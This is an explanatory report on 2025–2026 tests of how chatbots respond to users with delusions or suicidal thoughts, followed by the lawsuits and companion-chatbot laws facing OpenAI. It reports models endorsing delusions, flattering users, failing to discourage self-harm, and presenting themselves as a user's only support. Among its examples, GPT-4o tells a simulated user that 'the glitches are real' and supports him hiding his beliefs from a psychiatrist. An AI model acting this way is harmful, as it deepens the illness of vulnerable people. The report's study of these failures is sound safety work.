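GPT-4o did worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo, whose rate of delusional replies was 32.3%. The test used the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, so OpenAI's chatbot had become more likely to join in delusions well before the April 2025 update that made it more flattering. This would fit the report that OpenAI trained GPT-4o heavily on users' choices between replies, but the test cannot identify the cause.

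Newer, larger or reasoning models were not reliably better:

- **Newer:** Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite endorsed delusions in 61.9% of replies, up from 47.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.
- **Larger:** GPT-5.4 gave more delusional replies than the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini (15.6% against 11.2%). Claude Opus 4.7 expressed affection or a special bond about twice as often as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.
- **Reasoning:** Extra reasoning cut GPT-5.4's delusional replies by 2.6 percentage points, which could be chance. In one case, a Qwen model's written reasoning noted that it should not claim to be sentient "in a scientific sense". It then treated the exchange as role-play and told the user that this was the mission it had been born for.

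A model with a low rate of delusional replies can still be unsafe. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, had one of the lowest rates but discouraged self-harm in only 5.7% of replies. Some of the measured behaviours are harmless in context. For example, a reply congratulating a user on 30 days of sobriety got the maximum score for "positive affirmation", which counts as sycophancy.

The judge, GPT-5.1, also makes mistakes. In earlier checks, it agreed with the majority of human raters on 79.8% of labels, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.51. Random errors cannot explain the largest differences. If the judge had wrongly flagged a tenth of harmless replies as endorsing delusions, GPT-5.4 could hardly have scored as low as 1.2%. But the judge might favour the style of OpenAI's models because it is one of them, so smaller gaps between companies are less reliable.

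### The effect of a longer history

DelusionEval also tested GPT-5.4 with more of the original conversation included before each history. With 350 extra messages, the rate at which the model failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Any reply that did not discourage self-harm counted as a failure, even if it did not encourage it.

The comparison is imperfect because the two rates come from partly different conversations. Only conversations that already had 350 earlier messages could contribute to the second rate. The team repeated the analysis on a fixed set of histories for delusional replies and for discouraging violence, but the paper does not describe a similar check for self-harm. The self-harm histories also came from just six people.

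A long history might do harm simply because it contains more bad replies for the model to imitate. To separate this from length, the researchers fitted the equation

y = α + β₁(N/100) + β₂(p/0.1)

where y is the chance that a reply shows the behaviour, N is the number of added messages and p is the share of the chatbot's earlier replies that already showed it. With p held constant, each extra 100 messages raised delusional replies by about four percentage points and relationship replies by about six, and lowered replies discouraging harm by about four. At that rate, 350 messages would cost about 14 points, which is close to the 11-point change for self-harm. Length had no clear effect on sycophancy or on facilitating harm.

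Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) found in *"AI Psychosis" in Context* that a longer conversation history can also make a model safer. A researcher played "Lee", a depressed and isolated man who becomes convinced that he lives in a computer simulation, in a 116-turn conversation with GPT-5 Instant. The team then gave five models none of this conversation, the first 50 turns or all of it, followed by worrying messages such as a plan to stop psychiatric medication. Psychology-trained raters scored each reply for risk and safety from 0 to 3, without knowing which model had written it.

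| Model | Average risk | Average safety |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 1.51 | 0.37 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 |

As the conversation history grew, GPT-4o and Gemini became riskier, while Claude and GPT-5.2 gave safer replies. Without history, a remark about a simulated world could pass for fiction, but after 116 turns there was plenty of evidence that Lee was ill. The safer models often used the history to help him, for instance by taking responsibility for earlier mistakes so that a change of tone would not feel like a betrayal.

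GPT-5.4's decline in DelusionEval does not necessarily contradict this. GPT-5.4 is a different model, and DelusionEval's histories came from real people whose earlier messages may have shown less obvious signs of illness than Lee's. Nicholls and colleagues used a single invented story and collected only one reply per model for each combination of message and history. When they repeated two of these combinations five times, the replies were mostly consistent.

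The study used the original GPT-4o from May 2024, so it is especially relevant to the dispute over OpenAI's hurried launch. The model's risk score was 0.77 with no conversation history, 1.50 after 50 turns and 2.12 after 116. After 50 turns, it supported Lee hiding his beliefs from a psychiatrist. With the full history, it reassured him that "the glitches are real" when he wondered whether he was unwell. The weakness therefore existed at launch, and a test with a long conversation could have found it.

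This evidence supports one step of the Raines' argument, but only for delusions. Their son's case was about suicide and involved later versions of the model. One test message hinted at suicide in metaphors, and GPT-4o's reply was worrying because it welcomed the idea as a new beginning. But one exchange is not enough to show how the launch model would have responded to months of direct disclosures.

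### Scripted messages and simulated users

In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent the same 30 messages to fifteen models in late 2025. The messages represent a month in the life of a stressed, sleepless man who grows suspicious of technology, then becomes psychotic and incorporates the AI into his delusion. Four psychology students rated each day's reply. The table shows the day each model first treated the situation as a possible mental health problem, and on how many days it advised him to stop or limit his use of chatbots.

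| Model | First recognised the problem | Days it advised a break |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Day 3 | 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Day 5 | 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Day 6 | 24 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | Day 7 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | Day 14 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | Day 22 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Day 26 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro | Never | 0 |

The researchers describe four patterns. Claude Haiku 4.5 turned to medical language and told the man to step away almost at once, which they consider premature. The two GPT-5.1 models recognised the crisis but presented themselves as able to help with it. Others, including GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro, recognised it late and inconsistently. The models that never recognised it helped build the delusion.

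GPT-5.1 is the most relevant case for commercial pressure, because a chatbot that advises a break sends a user away. But staying with a frightened person can also be a sincere attempt to support him, and the test does not show which motive explains OpenAI's design. The man's messages are also fixed in advance, so he sends his fourth whether or not the chatbot has just urged him to see a doctor. The test therefore cannot show which approach would have worked on a real person.

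*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated users, who can react to a chatbot's replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 plays people with one of five vulnerabilities, such as mania or depression, and one of six aims, such as getting a belief confirmed, while also trying to draw out unsafe replies. The study ran each of the 30 combinations three times on each of nine chatbots, giving 810 conversations of up to ten turns.

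Another Claude model scored the conversations for concerning behaviour, from 1 for none to 10 for clearly harmful. Scores were highest with users who had psychosis or mania, and they rose as conversations went on. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best and xAI's Grok 4 did worst. Newer versions generally did better than older ones, except for Grok.

Because an Anthropic model played the user in a test that an Anthropic model won, Weilnhammer and colleagues repeated Claude's conversations with GPT-5 as both user and judge. Claude's score rose from 1.02 to 1.9, but this was still lower than GPT-5's 3.02 in the original test. They did not describe rerunning the other eight chatbots this way, so the check makes favouritism less likely but does not give a second full ranking. They also asked 27 clinicians to rate individual replies. The correlation between a clinician's ratings and the AI judge's was 0.49,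 slightly higher than the 0.41 between two clinicians. This suggests that the judge was about as reliable as a second clinician, though the clinicians did not agree closely with each other.

*AI Psychosis* (Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues, 2026) simulated users based on 1,166 real Reddit users, who had each posted at least 100 times in forums about experiences such as paranoia, hearing voices or feeling unreal. A small OpenAI model read five of each person's posts and imitated their style in a 34-turn conversation with GPT-5, Llama or Qwen. A classifier then rated each turn from 0 to 1 for its resemblance to posts from those forums.

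This "DelusionScore" rose over the conversations for these users, but stayed level or fell for users modelled on people who posted about subjects such as cooking and engineering. The rise was much smaller when the researchers made the chatbot consider the current score before replying. But the simulated user is a language model that itself tends to continue a theme, so it may contribute as much to a rising score as the chatbot does. The score also does not measure illness, because someone calmly discussing a past hallucination could resemble the forum posts too.

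### Self-harm and teenage users

Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, tested public chatbot products with simulated users who were thinking about or planning suicide. The six characters included a teenage boy and a teenage girl. Between May and July 2026, the team ran 960 conversations of 20 turns and used GPT-5.4 to count harmful behaviours, such as validating hopelessness or discouraging contact with other people.

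GPT-5.5 averaged 2.1 harmful behaviours per conversation and Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 1.4, but about half of the conversations with these two models still contained at least one. Grok 4.3 averaged 12.0. The four general chatbots averaged 5.0, which implies about 4.5 for the fourth, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Character.AI and Replika were the worst as a group, averaging about 15, and were more likely to encourage action when the user had moved from thoughts of suicide to a plan.

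These averages combine all six characters, so they do not show how ChatGPT or Gemini responds to teenagers. The teenage characters also did not use accounts registered to minors, so their conversations may not have triggered the extra limits OpenAI applies to younger users. Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT for Teens and found it an unacceptable risk, and that test is closer to what a real teenager would see.

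Six experts reviewed the definitions of harmful behaviours in Liao and colleagues' test separately from GPT-5.4's scoring, so their approval does not show that GPT-5.4 applied the definitions correctly. The test's characters also spoke in ways typical of Singapore, including Singlish, which may have affected how well some models understood them.

Chatbots now almost always recommend help when someone first mentions suicide. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the person refuses. In September 2026 they ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots, and every conversation included a referral. The simulated user then kept refusing help until the chatbot stopped suggesting it or the user had refused ten times.

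On average, Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending help through 9.94 refusals from the user and GPT-5.6 Luna through 8.17. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.01, usually stopping after the first refusal. Its predecessor, Claude Opus 5, answered one refusal with "I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere." In all five pairs of consecutive versions, the newer model stopped recommending help after fewer refusals. In OpenAI's two pairs, this number fell by about half.

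A Gemini model ranked first by this measure, and the company that did best in several delusion tests ranked last. But it isn't clear that repeating a hotline number is good care. The Claude models asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply after a refusal. Gemini 3.7 Flash asked about safety in only 0.7% of replies after the user changed the subject. Only 2% of all replies that urged the user to get help included a question about what was stopping them, which is one of the first things a person trained in suicide prevention would want to know.

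Chatbots that gave up quickly more often presented themselves as the user's support (the correlation between persistence and this behaviour was −0.80). They are still a concern for this reason, because a suicidal person who wants to talk only to the chatbot may find that it accepts that role.

### The app and the programming interface

Most of these researchers used the models through an API, without the system prompts, memory and filters of the consumer apps. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, tested how much this difference matters. They ran 20-turn conversations with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 through both the API and the app, starting from 14 opening messages about subjects such as conspiracies and delusions of grandeur. Research assistants copied the messages into the app by hand.

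ChatGPT-4o behaved much better in the app than through the API, where its rate of negative behaviours was nearly twice as high. It also referred users to help 40 times as often in the app. OpenAI's router may be one explanation. If the app tests took place after OpenAI introduced the router in late September 2025, some replies labelled ChatGPT-4o may have come from GPT-5. ChatGPT-5 behaved slightly worse in the app than through the API.

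API results can therefore make a product look either safer or more dangerous than it is. The comparison within the app is the most useful for ordinary users. In the app, ChatGPT-5 showed about a third as many negative behaviours as ChatGPT-4o, but it still averaged nearly one sycophantic remark per reply. In one conversation, ChatGPT-5 went along with a simulated user who kept chatting while claiming to be in an ambulance and then at the hospital.

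Results can also go out of date within weeks. In August 2025, an earlier project ran the same opening messages through ChatGPT-5's API, and negative behaviours outnumbered positive ones by about ten to one. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the test in early October, the ratio had roughly reversed under the same model name. OpenAI's 3 October release of an improved model for sensitive conversations probably explains the change.

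### What the developers reported in 2026

Independent tests take months to publish, so the companies' own reports are often the first evidence on a new model. Anthropic said in late 2025 that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages with a clear risk of suicide or self-harm, compared with 97.2% for the older Opus 4.1. The two models look almost equally safe on this test, which is a good reason to distrust single-message scores.

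Anthropic's later results were mixed. Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 that replies about suicide and self-harm had worsened in some respects, but that updates to its app's system prompt had largely fixed this. It found that Claude Opus 5 was comparable to Opus 4.8 on user wellbeing, but gave longer and more detailed replies than desirable in some harm-reduction conversations. Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, though Anthropic said it did about as well as Mythos 5 in longer conversations.

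These admissions are credible because they go against Anthropic's interest. They also show a practical problem with relying on a system prompt to fix a model, since Anthropic's prompt protects people who use its app, but another company that builds a companion chatbot on the same model has to write its own.

OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol, including in situations where the danger comes from the context rather than an explicit request, and applied limits for under-18s more consistently. None of the outside tests described here included GPT-6 Astra, so the evidence for these improvements still comes from OpenAI itself.

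### Whether the failures are avoidable

The delusion and self-harm tests that compared several companies mostly agree on which models do better:

| Test | Best results | Worst results |
|---|---|---|
| Moore and colleagues, endorsing delusions | GPT-5.4 models | Grok 4.20, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
| Nicholls and colleagues | GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.5 | Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-4o |
| Sterna and colleagues, recognising the crisis | Claude 4.5 models | Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 models |
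| Weilnhammer and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Grok 4 |
| Aquilina and colleagues | GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Small open-weight models |
| Liao and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 | Character.AI, Replika, Grok 4.3 |

Grok was in or near the worst group in all four tests that included it. The tests used different methods, including real histories, human raters and simulated users, so a flaw in one method could not easily produce this pattern. The main exception is refusals of help, where Claude gave up much sooner than Gemini Flash.

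The DelusionEval paper advises against comparing companies, because their models came out at different times. That caution is generally sensible, but it hardly affects the largest gap, which is between GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20. Their version labels suggest dates only four days apart in March 2026, yet Grok endorsed delusions about 50 times as often. The four newer models that Nicholls and colleagues tested also came out within a month of one another. Companies with similar technology at the same time produced very different results, so a modern chatbot does not have to endorse delusions frequently.

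One company's models also improved between versions. Claude Sonnet 4 never recognised the crisis in the 30-message script, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so on day 6. Part of the remedy may also require few resources. Aquilina and colleagues reduced the confirmation of delusions by having a model assess whether the user was delusional and then write itself guidance before replying. Assessing only the user's distress did not work. But the method helped the weakest models least, because they were also unreliable at spotting delusions.

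Other failures are proving harder to remove. GPT-5.4 almost never endorsed a delusion, but it failed to discourage self-harm in 30% of its replies in the self-harm histories, and longer conversations appeared to make this worse. Developers also have to avoid overreacting, because a chatbot that treats every odd remark as psychosis would drive away people who are well and might lose the trust of those who are not. New versions can undo earlier improvements, so a company has to repeat the tests for each release.

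The tests cannot explain why some companies lag behind. Nicholls and colleagues note that xAI has marketed Grok as uncensored, which suggests a deliberate choice about the product, but it isn't evidence that anyone at xAI weighed the risk to people with delusions and accepted it. A good model in 2026 also does not prove that OpenAI knew how to build one in 2024. OpenAI already had GPT-4 Turbo, which endorsed delusions half as often as GPT-4o in DelusionEval. But GPT-4 Turbo was also less likely to discourage self-harm, so keeping it would have protected some vulnerable users better and others worse.

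## The lawsuits and laws that followed

The tests show that chatbots still fail some vulnerable users, but not why companies released the models. Lawsuits can uncover those reasons because each side has to hand over relevant records. By December 2026, OpenAI faced dozens of lawsuits from users and bereaved families, and nine from state governments. New York and California had passed laws on companion chatbots, and the White House had obtained promises about outside auditors. Most of these measures concern what the chatbot tells users or what the company tells the public, and few address the decision to release a model.

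### The coordinated California cases

On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen M. Murphy grouped twelve lawsuits against OpenAI under the title "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases". San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) lists them, including the cases over Adam Raine, Allan Brooks, Jacob Irwin and Suzanne Adams. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted thirteen. The thirteenth was probably Taylor Rose Knowlton's, which Murphy left out because he had no sign that the lawyers had given proper notice.

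Coordination puts the preparation of all the cases under one judge, so lawyers need to question each witness only once. The cases remain separate, and different juries may still decide them. Seven sets of plaintiffs asked for coordination and OpenAI supported them, but the Raines and the executor of Adams's estate objected. The Raines had sued more than two months before anyone else, so they had the most to lose from a delay. Murphy paused all twelve cases until a new judge took over.

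That judge, Ethan P. Schulman, approved a leadership team in August for the plaintiffs, who by then were also suing Microsoft, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), from the small local outlet Focal News, reports that the number of coordinated cases had reached 33 by 1 December. Neither Murphy's order nor MLex's report gives a trial date.

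The records these lawsuits produce may matter as much as any verdict. In their petition for coordination, the plaintiffs' lawyers expected to question at least 20 company personnel and collect terabytes of records. Those could include the Slack messages about sycophancy that preceded the April 2025 update and the name of whoever approved its launch. The public might still not see them, because the lawyers also expect orders to keep some material confidential. The cases could also settle first, as Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI did.

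The lawyers told the court in their petition that the first eight cases all involved "the same version" of ChatGPT. That is true only if every update of GPT-4o counts as the same version. Adam Raine died two weeks before OpenAI released its most flattering update, while Brooks and Irwin had their crises after the company withdrew it. If each family has to prove a defect in the version its relative used, the cases have less in common than the lawyers suggested.

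One of the newer cases concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026. OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT more than two months earlier, so the case cannot be about that model alone. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents his family, says that he had no history of mental health problems and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. The complaint, as summarised by Focal News, alleges that ChatGPT answered his interest in Stoic philosophy with "dark philosophical statements" and romanticised death. It also alleges that when he asked whether he should kill himself, ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, his father says that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions.

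OpenAI promised in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) to start with the facts in such cases and to argue respectfully. The full chat logs will matter a great deal in this case, because a discussion of Marcus Aurelius and suffering could also be ordinary homework. It will also matter whether OpenAI's age-prediction system, which it began introducing that January, had identified him as a minor. If the allegations are accurate, the failure happened after OpenAI had reported large improvements in how its models handled self-harm.

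### What the families must prove

The first eight complaints all claim design defect, failure to warn and negligence. In California, the main requirements are:

- **Design defect.** The plaintiff can show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in foreseeable use. Alternatively, the plaintiff can show that the design was a substantial factor in the harm, and the company then has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.
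- **Failure to warn.** The company knew of a risk, or could have known of it from the science of the time. Ordinary users would not have recognised the danger, and the lack of a warning was a substantial factor in the harm.
- **Negligence.** The company owed the person a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable company would have, and thereby caused the harm.

Under strict liability, a company can be liable for a defective design even if it took all reasonable care. The hurried week of tests before GPT-4o's launch therefore matters little to a strict design-defect claim, but much more to a negligence claim, where the jury judges the company's conduct.

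The American judge Learned Hand expressed the idea of reasonable care as a formula. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L the size of that harm. Suppose a test of long conversations would have cost OpenAI $1 million and had a 10% chance of preventing $50 million of harm. P × L is then $5 million, so leaving out the test was careless. Delaying the launch by three months to repeat the existing tests might have cost $300 million and prevented almost nothing, because those tests covered other dangers. The figures are invented, and a California jury would weigh these factors without a formula. But they suggest that the families have a better negligence argument about the missing test than about the rushed schedule.

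To prove failure to warn, the families need to establish what OpenAI knew and when. The company wrote in August 2024 that users might come to depend on GPT-4o, so it can hardly claim that this risk was unforeseeable by 2025. Showing that a warning would have changed anything is harder. A man who believes he has discovered a new law of physics may ignore a notice that ChatGPT tends to agree with people, though parents who think their son uses it for homework might well act on a warning.

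Four of the first eight complaints also claim negligence per se, in which breaking a safety law can itself establish carelessness. They cite California's law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. One of the four, which also cites manslaughter, concerns Zane Shamblin, aged 23. His parents allege that ChatGPT caused his mental illness and suicide after its upgrade to GPT-4o, according to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025). OpenAI is contesting the coordinated cases. The word "deliberately" will be a serious obstacle for the families, because a model's reply is not obviously a deliberate act by the company. They would probably need evidence that OpenAI knew ChatGPT was encouraging suicide and let it continue.

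### Whether ChatGPT is a product

Strict liability, which does not require proof of carelessness, generally applies to products and not to services. OpenAI's filings call ChatGPT "a software-based service" (The National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). If Schulman agrees that ChatGPT is a service, the families would lose their strict liability claims.

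Earlier rulings differ on whether social media platforms are products. In 2023 a California state court dismissed a negligent-design claim against Meta because it considered Facebook "more akin to a service than a product". The same year, a federal court in California examined each disputed feature rather than treating entire platforms as products. Judge Conway took a similar approach to Character.AI in May 2025.

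OpenAI has a reasonable case, since ChatGPT runs on the company's own computers, changes from month to month and gives each person different replies, much as an adviser would. But courts developed strict liability partly because makers can inspect mass-produced goods for hidden dangers and ordinary buyers cannot. The same is true of a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users. Examining the chatbot feature by feature seems most sensible, because memory, age checks and the lack of parental alerts are easier to judge as design choices than a single sentence in a reply.

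The National Law Review doubts that the usual design-defect analysis fits chatbots, because no programmer writes the individual replies. It quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote that when a generative AI system does something, "we have no idea, at a specific or precise level, why". The families can answer that OpenAI chose the reward signals, the memory feature and the tests. They can also point to the October 2025 update, which greatly improved GPT-5's handling of psychosis and mania in under two months. That suggests a safer design was feasible by then, though it does not prove that OpenAI could have built one in 2024.

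The California law AB 316, in force since January 2026, also bars defendants that developed or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability.

Whether ChatGPT is a product also affects which evidence a jury may hear. In California, plaintiffs generally cannot use a company's later safety improvements to prove negligence, because allowing it could discourage companies from making them. But the state's Supreme Court allowed such evidence in strict liability cases in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974). If ChatGPT is a product, the families may be able to present the parental controls and the safety router as evidence of an earlier defect.

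OpenAI's best argument against strict liability is that ChatGPT is a service. If a court agreed, people could still sue the company for negligence, as patients sue doctors. The cases would then depend more on OpenAI's conduct, including how it tested its models and who approved the launches.

### Causation, misuse and speech

OpenAI's answer in the Raine case shows how it is likely to defend the other lawsuits. Claims Journal reported that OpenAI argues the full chat history shows ChatGPT did not cause Adam's death. The families do not have to prove that the chatbot was the only cause, so an earlier illness does not defeat a claim. But they must prove that its replies were a substantial factor in the harm, and courts have traditionally been reluctant to hold one party responsible for another person's suicide.

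OpenAI also blames Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use", in a filing quoted by Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. In California, misuse is a complete defence only if the company could not reasonably have foreseen it. That will be difficult to show because OpenAI had written rules for how ChatGPT should reply to suicidal users. If the user is partly at fault, that usually only reduces the damages. For example, if a jury awarded $10 million and found the user 30% responsible, OpenAI would pay $7 million.

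The company also cites a term under which users agree not to rely on ChatGPT's output "as a sole source of truth or factual information". This may help the company defend against a lawsuit over bad tax advice, but it has little to do with a chatbot that encouraged a boy to keep his distress from his mother.

Free speech is also at issue in another lawsuit, over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. A woman whose husband died there says that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. OpenAI replied in September 2026 that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The following month, she argued that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).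 OpenAI's argument that it could not have known is weaker when the person at risk is the user and has told ChatGPT about the risk for months.

If OpenAI argued that ChatGPT's replies are protected speech and a court agreed, the court might bar claims that ChatGPT should not have praised a theory or discussed death. It would have less reason to bar claims that OpenAI failed to check ages, test long conversations or tell a parent.

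OpenAI also cites Section 230 in the Raine case. That law shields online services from liability for content that others provide, so it applies less clearly to ChatGPT, which writes its own replies, although OpenAI can point out that it does so in response to what users type. The National Law Review notes that plaintiffs increasingly base their claims on design features to avoid this defence.

### The federal ruling in the Soelberg case

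Stein-Erik Soelberg's estate sued OpenAI in federal court over his death, while his mother's estate sued in state court over hers. OpenAI asked Judge Richard Seeborg to dismiss or pause the federal case in favour of the state one. He refused on 13 April 2026, the Daily Journal reported.

Federal courts can step aside for a similar state case only in exceptional circumstances. Seeborg doubted that the state case would settle everything in the federal one, because ChatGPT might have contributed to one death and not the other. According to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*, he also wrote that OpenAI had "repeatedly" misstated the law. He decided only that two courts could hear related cases, and did not rule on whether ChatGPT was defective or caused either death. Hagens Berman, the estate's law firm, lists the ruling as "Motion to Dismiss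 Denied", which could give the impression that he had evaluated the estate's claims.

One part of Seeborg's reasoning could still matter in other cases. He observed that a failure-to-warn claim depends on what the company knew about a particular risk, and that the risk of Soelberg harming himself may differ from the risk of him harming his mother. The puzzling emails that OpenAI's leaders received in March 2025 are evidence that they knew of strange beliefs among users, but much weaker evidence that OpenAI knew such a user might kill someone.

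### State suits over claims of safety

Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June 2026 under its consumer protection laws. In September a federal judge, ruling on which court should hear the case, sent it back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states used the same outside lawyers and that their suits share many identical passages. The states mainly allege that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were harmful. The harms they cite include encouraging suicide and delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and collecting children's data without proper consent. They also allege that OpenAI rushed from one release to the next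 without enough safety testing, and that it used sycophancy and imitation of human emotion to make users dependent.

OpenAI has disputed similar accusations before. It said in 2024 that it "didn't cut corners" on safety when it launched GPT-4o, and in 2025 that it does not measure success by the time people spend on ChatGPT.

To win a deception case, a state generally has to prove that the company made a statement likely to mislead consumers about something important to them. It usually does not have to show that anyone was injured, whereas a family suing over an injury has to link the chatbot's replies to one person's death or illness. The states can therefore avoid the most difficult question in the Raine case, which is what would have happened to Adam without ChatGPT.

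A family seeks compensation, while a state can ask for penalties for each violation and a court order changing how the company behaves. New Mexico won both from Meta without a finding that a chatbot had harmed any particular child.

OpenAI's specific claims are the easiest to test. The states cite its unfulfilled pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research and the 12+ and 13+ ratings it claimed for its app. A broad description such as "trustworthy and reliable" is harder to prove false because a court may treat it as ordinary sales talk. OpenAI can also point out that it published some unfavorable information itself, including the warning about emotional reliance in GPT-4o's system card and the lower scores for GPT-5.1, though the states could reply that parents do not read system cards.

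The allegation of insufficient testing most directly concerns the decision to release. But under a pure deception claim, poor testing matters only if it makes the company's statements misleading. A company that released an untested chatbot and made no promises about safety might escape such a claim, and OpenAI could reduce its legal risk by publishing less. That would hurt vulnerable users, since outside researchers rely on those publications. Many consumer laws also prohibit "unfair" practices, which can cover a harmful release even when the company deceived no one.

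### Laws on companion chatbots

New York and California passed the first state laws written specifically for companion chatbots. Both laws specify what operators must do while people are using their chatbots.

| | California's SB 243 | New York's companion law |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | 1 January 2026 | 5 November 2025 |
| Chatbots covered | Those capable of meeting a user's social needs and sustaining a relationship | Those designed to simulate a sustained human relationship |
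| Suicide and self-harm | A published protocol for preventing such content and referring users to crisis services | Reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer users to crisis services |
| Notice that it is not human | When a reasonable person could be misled; for known minors, also every three hours with a reminder to take a break | At the start, though no more than once a day, and every three hours in a continuing conversation |
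| Sexual content | Reasonable measures to keep explicit images and suggestions from known minors | No specific rule |
| Reporting | Annual, from July 2027 | None |
| Enforcement | Lawsuits by injured people, for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | State attorney general, up to $15,000 a day |

ChatGPT probably falls under California's definition, which depends on what a chatbot can do. OpenAI could more easily dispute that ChatGPT falls under New York's, by saying that it designed ChatGPT as a general assistant. But New York's definition mentions features that ChatGPT has, such as remembering earlier conversations to personalise later ones.

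California bars an operator from letting a companion chatbot talk to users unless the operator has a self-harm protocol, and New York imposes a similar condition. But neither law requires a company to test a new model before release, set a minimum score or delay a version that does worse than the last one. OpenAI could have complied with both laws in April 2025 and still launched the update that flattered users.

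Neither law has a rule on delusional reinforcement. Allan Brooks's belief that he had made a mathematical discovery, for example, would not have required a crisis referral. A notice every three hours that ChatGPT was not human would not have helped much either, because he already knew that and still mistakenly believed what it told him about mathematics.

The annual reports that California requires may also reveal less than they appear to. Operators must state how many crisis referrals they issued and describe their protocols. A high number of referrals could mean either that the safeguard worked or that it kept failing the same user, as the dispute over Adam Raine's referrals shows. The state would learn more from how often chatbots encouraged self-harm after a referral. An earlier version of SB 243 would have required regular outside audits of compliance, but legislators removed that provision.

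Another California bill, AB 1064, would have gone much further by barring companies from offering children companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm, among other dangers. A company would have needed good evidence that a chatbot was safe before offering it to minors. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on the day he signed SB 243, saying it could lead to a complete ban on minors using these tools. His concern was reasonable, because no company can guarantee that a chatbot will never produce a harmful reply, and much would have depended on how courts interpreted "foreseeably capable".

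California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. But the law defines catastrophic risk as a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, through means such as weapons or cyberattacks. A chatbot that endangered thousands of vulnerable people one at a time would not meet this definition. OpenAI's 2024 tests for catastrophic risks also left out this kind of harm.

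Legislators in Washington and other states took up their own companion-chatbot bills in 2026. To affect the decision to release a model, such a law would need to require tests on long conversations and give someone the power to stop the launch if the model fails those tests.

### Outside auditors

The most recent federal measure is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies agreed on standards that include independent audits and protection against unintended access to computer systems, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). In early December, the administration's AI task force met representatives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX and set a deadline for hiring outside auditors, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets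 deadline for external auditor*.

By 31 December, each of the six companies in the accord is supposed to form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same. Character.AI is not one of the six. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the accord carries no penalty for missing the deadline. Standards for internal controls and reviews by company boards follow in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

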